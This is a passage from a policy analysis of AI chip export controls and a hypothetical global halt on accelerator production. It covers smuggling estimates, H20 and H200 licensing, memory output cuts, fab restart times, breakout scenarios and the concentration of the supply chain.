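The April 2025 rule had a much sharper effect. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month and none in China in the next quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. It sold about $650 million of them elsewhere. Nvidia also disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

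Yet Nvidia's total revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1% in that quarter, to $33.8 billion. H20 sales had dropped by $4 billion, so sales of its other chips must have risen by about $3.6 billion. The rule stopped almost all legal supply to one country, but the world as a whole bought about as much as before. The biggest difference between an export control and a production limit is that the export control leaves Nvidia free to sell Microsoft the chips it cannot sell Alibaba. While factories are running at full capacity, the control mostly affects who gets the chips.

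### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies built up large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, before the second rule took effect. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that chip controls typically take one to two years to have their full effect, because companies can keep using chips they bought earlier. He therefore thinks the success of DeepSeek's models, which appeared in late 2024 and early 2025, does not prove that the controls had failed.

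The most concentrated rush was for memory. On 2 December 2024 BIS announced restrictions on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, but it gave companies until the end of the month to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped several million HBM stacks to China in those weeks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so each million would be enough for 125,000 chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those 125,000 chips equal about 96,000 H100 equivalents, or as much compute as six months of H20 sales.

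Buyers can also rush to beat a rule that never takes effect. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware linked the surge to the approaching AI Diffusion Rule, but also asked whether some of the machines were going to China. The rule would have imposed licensing worldwide from 15 May, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains, but BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

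A deadline for a global halt would probably cause a similar rush to buy chips, with less room for purchases to grow. Buyers in China or Malaysia could bid for chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the world as a whole can hoard only what the factories make, and in 2026 they had little spare capacity. The greater danger is that the last few months of production would go to the buyers who most wanted to hide their chips.

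### Estimates of smuggling

Chip smuggling to China seems to have been modest before 2024, while companies there could still buy powerful chips legally or had only just lost access to them. Researchers have since tried to measure it in three main ways.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. When sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. It combined such evidence in a simulation and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

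ChinaTalk kept that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The result was very sensitive to news. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after American prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100e. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Dividing by a quarter would give 1.1 million H100e, but Epoch also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, which lowers the median to 530,000.

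On the resale side, Epoch AI follows CNAS in multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling instead of using a vendor.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
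| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | to the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | to the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree more closely than the underlying data justify. ChinaTalk and Epoch both borrowed from CNAS, so they aren't independent. The resale method assumes that a typical vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range wide enough to fit almost any total. On the export side, nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the roughly 50,000 missing GPUs went to China. Epoch's combined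 range is narrower than either of the two ranges behind it mainly because Epoch averaged them.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The *Financial Times* found that over $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China between April and July 2025, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. At the same rate, the $3.2 billion trade gap would be around 140,000 H100e, so Malaysia alone would account for about a fifth of Epoch's central estimate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low.

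Smugglers responded quickly when the April 2025 rule cut off legal supply. The *Financial Times* documented 44,000 H100e of smuggled chips arriving over roughly three months, or about 15,000 a month. Measured by arithmetic speed, that matches the rate at which Nvidia had been selling H20s, so known smuggling alone replaced the lost supply, although some of those chips would have arrived anyway.

Smugglers could do this because they had to divert only a small share of the millions of accelerators Nvidia was making for other customers. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of all the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. After a global halt, there would be no new chips to divert, so smugglers would have to take chips from existing data centres, where the owners would probably notice.

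### H20 and H200 licences since July 2025

The US government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to sales of the much faster H200.

BIS published the terms in January 2026, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarises them. BIS would consider each application separately, and a company could sell China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers. Chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, which meant paying a 25% tariff on entry. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, estimated that the rule could allow China to buy up to a million chips, with about four times the compute that China could make itself that year.

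Actual deliveries were much slower. tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini* reported that Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February. By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the companies held off buying after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted to promote Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

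Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The halt covers the H20 and H200, which are both Hopper chips. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

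At that time, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reports summarised in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong amount to 600,000 H100e. If Beijing let them in, they would more than double the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers had bought legally from foreign companies by the end of 2025.

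The United States has turned to restricting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to data centres anywhere that give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies. The rule can apply to chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so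 there are no results yet.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress expected no effect on total revenue because Nvidia had a large backlog of orders. If she is right, this rule will also redirect chips without reducing the number made.

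### How large was the cut to China's supply?

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different sources of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counted only official imports and Huawei's chips, and put the share at just over 5% and falling at the end of 2025. The next table adds the other sources one at a time, using Epoch's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figures for smaller Chinese chipmakers and rented compute.

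| What the total includes | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Official imports and Huawei chips | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Also chips from smaller Chinese makers | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 3.0 million | 15% |

The third row fits Epoch's later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, including rented compute, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article independently reached almost the same number by starting from the compute needs of Chinese AI models. This agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that it could be luck.

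The shares don't measure how much the controls reduced China's supply, because that depends on what China would have bought without them. China used to provide at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, so a rough estimate of what China would have bought is a fifth of that, or 2.6 million. Chinese customers legally bought about 0.44 million, which is 83% less. The shortfall drops to 58% if Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is included, and to around 18% if the million or so H100e that Chinese customers rented abroad are included too.

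China's share might have fallen anyway, because American companies greatly increased their spending in these years. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are also very uncertain. Across Epoch's range for smuggling, the shortfall before counting rented chips runs from 22% to 72%. Still, a legal restriction that looked like a cut of more than 80% probably left Chinese companies with the use of most of the Nvidia compute they might otherwise have had, and the largest leak was probably the legal renting of chips abroad. A global production limit would not have this leak, because renting a chip in Malaysia doesn't add to the world's total compute.

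### Memory makers cut their own output

In 2022 demand for phones and PCs slumped after the pandemic boom, and memory prices collapsed. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, cut the number of wafers it processed by about 30% from October. Micron announced a 20% cut in November and had increased it to nearly 30% by June 2023. SK Hynix halved its planned investment for 2023. Samsung, the largest producer, did not announce a cut until April 2023, when it also reported a 96% fall in quarterly profit.

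Output fell more slowly than these announcements suggest. A memory wafer takes around three months to process, so a cut in new wafers doesn't reduce supply to customers until the next quarter. Manufacturers and their customers also had large stocks to sell or use first. Prices of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, kept falling until the autumn of 2023, about a year after the first cuts, and then rose by double-digit percentages in early 2024.

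The deepest cuts came near the end. TrendForce reported that Samsung halved its flash output starting in September 2023, and that its big plant in Xi'an, China, was back to about 70% of capacity by March 2024. Samsung had kept its machines and staff in place, so it could raise output again as soon as prices were high enough.

This is good evidence that a chipmaker can run well below capacity for a year or more without losing the ability to produce, but doing so is expensive. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion) in 2023, though falling prices caused most of that loss and Samsung cut production to limit it. A government that wanted to keep accelerator plants idle but ready would presumably have to cover such costs.

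The companies cut production of goods that were selling at a loss and protected HBM, which was still profitable. Under a limit on AI accelerators, they would instead have to stop making their most profitable products while customers offered ever more for them. Samsung's delay also suggests that some companies might be slow to comply. It kept its output up for months while its competitors cut theirs, although it stood to gain as much from higher prices as they did.

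### Freezes, fires and earthquakes

Accidents show how long a fab takes to restart when everyone involved wants it running again.

| Event | Time to recover | Loss reported by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut at Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, February 2021 | About six weeks to near-normal production | About 71,000 wafers |
| Fire at Renesas's Naka plant in Japan, March 2021 | Four weeks to restart, 14 weeks to full capacity | 23 damaged machines |
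| Magnitude 7.2 earthquake in Taiwan, April 2024 | Over 70% of TSMC's machines within ten hours | About NT$3 billion |
| Magnitude 6.4 earthquake in Taiwan, January 2025 | Days for most TSMC production | About NT$5.3 billion |

In Texas, a winter storm overwhelmed the electricity grid and the local utility cut off large users. Samsung's plant was undamaged but took six weeks to recover. When a fab loses power, it also loses the clean air and steady temperature its processes depend on, so engineers have to clean and recalibrate the machines and throw away many half-finished wafers.

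The Renesas fire began in a single wafer-plating machine. The plant made chips for cars, which were already scarce, so carmakers and equipment suppliers sent their own staff to help with repairs. Even with that help, the plant took more than three months to return to full capacity.

TSMC's plants recovered much faster from the earthquakes because they are built to withstand them. Earthquake losses in January 2025 were about $160 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue for that quarter, and TSMC did not change its forecast.

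Under an agreement to halt production, a fab would shut down in an orderly way, so it would probably lose fewer wafers than these plants did. The recovery times suggest that if the agreement collapsed, an intact plant could be processing wafers again within weeks and delivering chips a few months later. But none of these plants was idle for a year, so we can't infer from them how a restart would go after staff had found other jobs and suppliers had closed.

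### What shortages did to prices and investment

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 began when demand for electronics jumped during the pandemic and carmakers that had cancelled chip orders wanted chips again. A Commerce Department survey found that the typical manufacturer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 because of the shortage.

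Chipmakers raised their prices and built more factories. TSMC's yearly investment rose from about $17 billion in 2020 to $36 billion in 2022, and the United States passed a law with $39 billion in subsidies for chip plants. A glut of memory chips followed in 2022 because new capacity kept arriving after demand had weakened.

Memory has been scarce again since 2025, this time because of AI. Making HBM takes up factory space that could have been used for ordinary DRAM, so prices rose for both. At the start of 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by more than half in a single quarter. Micron had just raised its planned investment for the year from $18 billion to $20 billion, and other producers were expanding too.

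High profits on the Chinese black market attract new smugglers, just as high DRAM prices attract new factories, though on a smaller scale. Epoch AI found that restricted chips could sell there for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million.

A production limit on accelerators would deliberately create a shortage, so investors would face the same pressure to add supply. They couldn't respond by building accelerator plants if inspectors were watching the few companies able to run them. Their money would go instead to whatever the agreement didn't prevent, such as older chips, repair, smuggling or factories outside its reach.

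### What none of these cases tested

None of the four cases was a worldwide cut that the main producers had agreed to keep. The export controls applied to one group of buyers, the memory makers acted separately and for profit, and nobody chose the accidents or the shortages. In nearly every case, buyers and sellers both worked hard to restore supply, so it probably recovered faster than it would if the largest governments were trying to prevent it.

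The H200 comes closest to being an exception. From January 2026, American law allowed hundreds of thousands of these chips into China. Nvidia wanted to sell them and Chinese companies wanted to buy them, but few got through because Beijing withheld its approval. When Washington alone had tried to stop the trade, Nvidia redesigned its chips and smugglers supplied the rest. This suggests that a government can restrict its own companies' imports more effectively than a foreign government can. But Beijing was protecting its own chip industry and did not want to reduce the country's total compute, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that also covered Huawei.

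## Could production restart or move elsewhere?

A halt in accelerator production lasts only as long as nobody can make many accelerators outside it. Breakout time measures that risk. It is the time a state or company would need to regain a given amount of unrestricted compute. The amount depends on the goal, since a secret project may need only one large cluster, while a country rebuilding its AI industry would need millions of chips. Three amounts cover most of the range: 200,000 H100e, which could repeat the largest known training run in about a month; 2 million, a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025; and 20 million, all of that stock.

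For a plant that starts from nothing and then runs at a steady rate:

**breakout time = delay before the first delivery + amount needed ÷ monthly output**

Suppose the delay is seven months and output is then 1.3 million H100e a month, the world's rate of sales in late 2025. Making the first 200,000 H100e would take seven months and about five days, so for small amounts nearly all the protection comes from the delay. Making 20 million would take 22 months.

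New supply could come from plants that now make other chips, from accelerator plants left idle, or from producers outside the agreement.

### Switching phone chips to accelerators

Convertible capacity is factory capacity that makes other products now but could make accelerators. In 2025, AI used only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic capacity, so most of it was convertible. Phones are the next-largest use of TSMC's 3 nm process, which the main accelerators adopted in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 phone wafers for 2026 could instead yield about 700,000 Nvidia Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million Google TPU v7s.

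By the makers' own specifications, a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and a Rubin as about 8.5. The same wafers would therefore add 3.5 million H100e as TPUs or 6 million as Rubins, compared with world sales of about 13 million in 2025. (H100e measures only peak speed, so the two may be closer in useful work.)

Much smaller diversions would matter too. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 5% of the phone wafers would make 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUs. That is 700,000 to 850,000 H100e, more than Huawei's estimated output in 2025. TSMC would need about 4,000 wafers for Rubins or 6,000 for TPUs to make 200,000 H100e, roughly 1% of the phone total. Inspectors who only counted wafers would miss the diversion, because the plant would still be processing the same number.

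But processors are useless for this without memory and packaging. Each Rubin has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the same as Nvidia's B300, so 700,000 Rubins would need about 200 million GB. That is around 5% of the world's HBM demand in 2026, based on figures from Chiam and colleagues. Memory makers had almost no HBM to spare, so they would have to convert lines that make ordinary DRAM.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and the newest kind takes nearly four times as much. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but that figure ignores the extra wafer capacity HBM needs. At four to one, the freed wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about 20% of demand. That would still be enough for about 3 million Rubins, so the shortage is in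 the specialised equipment that drills connections through memory chips and stacks them, not in memory wafers.

Packaging would be a similar hurdle. A wafer holds about ten accelerators, so 700,000 Rubins would need about 70,000 wafers, or around 5% of TSMC's 2026 capacity for CoWoS, its packaging process. In a normal year, AI companies have already booked that capacity, but it would be available if a halt had emptied the packaging and HBM lines without dismantling them.

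Governments could therefore leave phone production running and still prevent a breakout, provided they kept HBM stacking and advanced packaging closed. If they stopped only accelerator processors, HBM and advanced packaging would still be available to anyone who could divert a few thousand wafers.

Switching TSMC's production from phone chips to AI accelerators would take about five months. TSMC already makes both on the same process, but it can't turn half-finished phone wafers into accelerators, so it would have to start new wafers. If these took around three months to process, as memory wafers do, the first accelerators would reach customers about ten weeks later.

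#### Why the reserve is shrinking

AI is expected to use just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026, so switching all the remaining wafers to AI would raise its supply by two-thirds. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027, when the same switch would add only 16%. Anyone trying to evade a cap on accelerators would then have far fewer phone wafers to divert.

Some of the reserve is moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm process as phone makers switch to it. AMD already plans to use that process for the main processor dies of its MI400 accelerator, so inspectors would have to watch both the older process and the 2 nm one.

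If accelerator production halted completely and TSMC filled the empty lines with phone and PC chips, Taiwan would lose less money and engineers would keep their jobs. But nearly all of TSMC's 3 nm capacity would then be convertible to accelerators, and every line could switch back in about five months.

### Restarting idle plants or rebuilding dismantled ones

Idle plants would take slightly longer to start supplying chips again. After accidents in 2021, a Samsung plant took six weeks to reach near-normal production and a Renesas plant took fourteen weeks to reach full capacity. Processing the wafers would then take three months, and getting from finished wafer to sale would take another ten weeks, about eight of them for packaging and testing. The total delay would be about seven to nine months, assuming that the machines are intact and the staff can be found, which would become less likely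 the longer the plants stood idle.

A company with a hidden stock of finished processor dies and HBM could produce accelerators sooner, because it would need only the eight weeks for packaging and testing. Inspectors would therefore have to count loose dies and memory stacks as carefully as finished accelerators.

The MIRI draft would require a member to give twelve months' notice before leaving. A company could restart an idle plant in that time, so the notice period would protect other members only if inspectors stayed and the plants remained shut until it ended.

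Dismantling the plants would add years, but how many depends on what governments remove.

**Packaging lines.** Packaging equipment that used to arrive in three to six months now takes as long as eight, Tom's Hardware reports. TSMC was on course to raise its monthly packaging capacity from about 66,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to over 130,000 a year later. If it could rebuild at the same pace after an eight-month wait, and each wafer carried about 25 H100e, it would have made its first 200,000 H100e about a year after the decision to rebuild, and 2 million after about 15 months. These are minimum times because they leave out installing and adjusting the first machines.

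**EUV machines.** ASML shipped 44 of its standard extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. Its expansion plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The current model can expose 230 wafers an hour. TSMC's reported target for 3 nm production is 165,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 20 exposures and the machines average half their rated speed, TSMC would need about 40 of them to meet that target.

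That is only seven months of ASML's 2026 output, or a little over four months at the rate implied for 2028. Other customers are also waiting, and ASML expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, but a government that wanted replacements quickly could put its own fabs first. Scrapping EUV machines would therefore delay production only briefly unless the agreement also stopped ASML from replacing them. The agreement would also have to cover upgrades, because ASML sells packages that make existing machines faster. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, will expose 260 wafers an hour.

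TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. In Taiwan, it typically builds a fab in two to three years. Much of that time is spent constructing the building and its cleanrooms.

All these estimates assume that the suppliers of machines and materials survive. If governments also closed ASML and its suppliers, and their engineers dispersed, the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest would be more plausible.

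### Chinese production

China already has a small, separate source of accelerators. Huawei designs the most important chips, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes processors, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with the weaknesses already described.

*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is China's only foundry for 7 nm-class chips. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It doesn't publish its output of 7 nm wafers or the share of chips on those wafers that work, so outsiders can't convert that percentage into a number of accelerators. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that 15 Chinese chip designers were competing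 for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity in July.

SMIC's revenue is weak evidence about AI chips. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* reports record third-quarter sales of $3.19 billion, but SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected result to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. He expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

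SMIC is improving its process without EUV machines. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a recent Huawei phone chip found that SMIC had packed its circuits more densely, though the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals.

The production lines that make those phone chips could also be converted to make accelerators. According to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, Huawei has shipped over 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since August 2023. That is roughly 30 million a year. If a phone processor needs a tenth as much silicon as an accelerator, the same silicon could make 3 million accelerators a year. Large dies fail much more often than small ones, but even a third of that number would exceed Huawei's 2025 accelerator output. This estimate is very rough and leaves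 out memory.

Memory may be the tighter limit. A million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would need 8 million HBM stacks. Chinese buyers can no longer legally import them, and Samsung's last-minute shipments came to only several million. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT has begun mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, but the products CXMT announced were memory chips for phones and similar devices. There is no reliable public figure for CXMT's HBM output. Huawei is also designing its own memory.

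Huawei has moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and says each generation will roughly double computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the current 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each has half to three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 would provide 80,000 to 120,000 H100e, about as much as companies worldwide bought every two or three days in late 2025.

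#### Lithography without ASML

SMIC relies on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength than EUV and must print the finest layers in several passes. ASML still sells Chinese customers the DUV models that export rules permit, and it expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Chinese replacements are at an early stage. Li (2026) reported in July 2026, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine. The target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its simpler "dry" machines have processed over 10 million wafers, but Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform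 at CIIE* repeats this claim without independent confirmation. Those machines can print only the coarser layers of an advanced chip.

EUV is much further away. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, exhibited a light source in autumn 2026 but did not switch it on. The company says it produces over 15 watts. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* compares this with roughly 500 watts for a commercial machine. The real gap is probably wider. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao seems to measure power where the light originates, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light and lost some of it.

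A rival start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November to develop its own light source, the Russian technology site iXBT reported. ASML's EUV machines sell for about $270 million each, roughly 40 times that amount. EUVIC says its prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and testing light-sensitive coatings, tasks that need far less power than chip production.

The most serious effort appears to be in Shenzhen, where a team that includes former ASML engineers finished a full prototype of an EUV machine in early 2025. According to The Tribune, the machine generates EUV light but has not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to make one by 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic.

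### Breakout times compared

Times in the table are measured from the decision to resume production, except for Huawei's, which is measured from the start of the agreement because Huawei would already be operating outside it. All of them assume that nobody intervenes. The phone row uses Rubins and a quarter of the 3 nm phone wafers, with HBM and packaging lines intact. The packaging row assumes that logic and memory plants restart while the new equipment is on order.

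| Source of supply | 200,000 H100e | 2 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone wafers switched to accelerators | 6 months | 9 months | nearly 4 years |
| Idle accelerator plants restarted | 7–9 months | 8–10 months | about 2 years |
| Scrapped packaging lines rebuilt | about 1 year | 15 months | over 2 years |
| Demolished fabs rebuilt | 2½–5 years | 2½–5 years | 4–6 years |
| Huawei, at its 2025 output | 4–5 months | nearly 4 years | 38 years |
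| Huawei, if output doubles every year | 4 months | nearly 2 years | nearly 5 years |

Huawei could supply the chips for one large cluster sooner than any other source, but it would be among the slowest to rebuild a large industry. A global halt that excluded Huawei could still cut world production by more than 90%, but it would not stop China from acquiring enough new chips to train a leading model within half a year.

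The rows also depend on when the halt begins, because they are based on the industry's size in late 2025. If TSMC's capacity triples by the end of 2027, as some forecasts suggest, the restarted plants would produce 20 million H100e much faster. Newer chip designs would also shorten the time, because each wafer would carry more compute. The seven-to-nine-month delay before the first delivery would stay about the same.

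### Is the supply chain becoming less concentrated?

Packaging is spreading to more companies. A DIGITIMES forecast reported by UDN says that Taiwan's ASE could reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and the American firm Amkor 20,000. Their combined capacity would be about the same as TSMC's at the end of 2025. Most of the growth comes from server processors, which TSMC no longer has room for, but these lines could also be converted to package AI chips. Chiam and colleagues note that Amkor has already packaged H200s.

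Intel offers a different method called EMIB, which connects chips with small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for its TPU v9 a year later. Another Taiwanese company, Powertech, will start packaging one of AMD's server processors in late 2027. GlobalFoundries has a five-year, $2 billion contract to make interposers in the United States for TSMC, with production due to rise in the first half of 2028. The contract adds a source of interposers, but another company still has to assemble the packages.

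A halt at TSMC's packaging plants would therefore be less effective in 2028 than in 2025. Taiwan could still close ASE and Powertech, but it would need American or South Korean help to stop Amkor and Intel. Most of these packagers would still depend on TSMC for processors and on the same three companies for HBM.

Logic chip production also shows small signs of change. Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and won contracts for Tesla's next two AI chips, though Tesla will also use TSMC. But TSMC remains dominant, and ASML is still the only commercial source of EUV machines. The supply chain is becoming less concentrated in packaging but has barely changed at the steps that are hardest to copy.

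*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Advanced packaging is approaching the bottom of the nuclear range, with five companies: TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Powertech. Inspectors could still monitor five companies, but a rule written for TSMC alone would soon be out of date.

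*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can monitor new chip production because so few plants are involved, and that they could lose this ability if the supply chain spread out. Barnett thinks a new way of making chips without giant fabs is unlikely soon, because new processes have historically taken decades to mature. On present evidence, additional suppliers using existing methods are the more immediate concern.

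### Would a rival chain take a decade?

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* says a rival supply chain would probably take over a decade to build, and the history of EUV supports this. ASML's first demonstration machines used light sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and it began volume production with 250-watt sources in 2018. If the Shenzhen prototype followed the same schedule from 2025, China would reach volume production in 2036.

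China could be faster, since it knows the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. But it has to replace much more than the light source. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports that an ASML machine contains hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

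Critics counter that controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. ASML's finance chief says the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten limits on equipment sales, would push China to build its own machines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML earns around €9 billion a year in China, so it has a strong reason to make this argument. Chinese state media similarly describe the move to domestic chips as irreversible.

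Some of the data fit that argument. Soha reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of China's wafer-making equipment market to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028. Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines have done particularly well. SMIC has also gained Chinese customers because of American rules. Those customers might otherwise have bought Nvidia chips made by TSMC.

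But a growing share of the Chinese equipment market does not necessarily mean a growing share of world compute. Huawei made about 4% of the compute sold in 2025, and SMIC's customers were short of capacity a year later. The controls may well have increased Chinese investment while depriving China of the machines it most needed. China was already trying to reduce imports before 2022, so nobody can know how quickly it would have developed its own equipment without the controls.

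The ten-year estimate looks sound for copying the whole leading chain, but it is a poor estimate of breakout time. China already makes more than 200,000 H100e a year with machines older than EUV. An agreement that relied on the difficulty of EUV would limit the size of a rival industry, but it would not prevent a rival from making enough chips for one dangerous project.

How fast that industry could grow depends partly on ASML's DUV sales. If ASML stopped supplying China and Chinese companies made only five immersion machines a year, SMIC would struggle to double its output every year, but it could keep using the machines it already owns for as long as it could maintain them. A ban on new sales would also give China even more reason to replace ASML. If China joined a global halt, it would have less need for its own accelerators, but it might still want the machines to make chips for phones,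 cars and weapons.

### Compute overhang

A restriction may eventually end, either by agreement or because it collapses. Some fear that unused capacity would then come into use all at once and cause a sudden jump in AI development, a concern known as compute overhang. The size of the jump would depend on what kept growing during the restriction.

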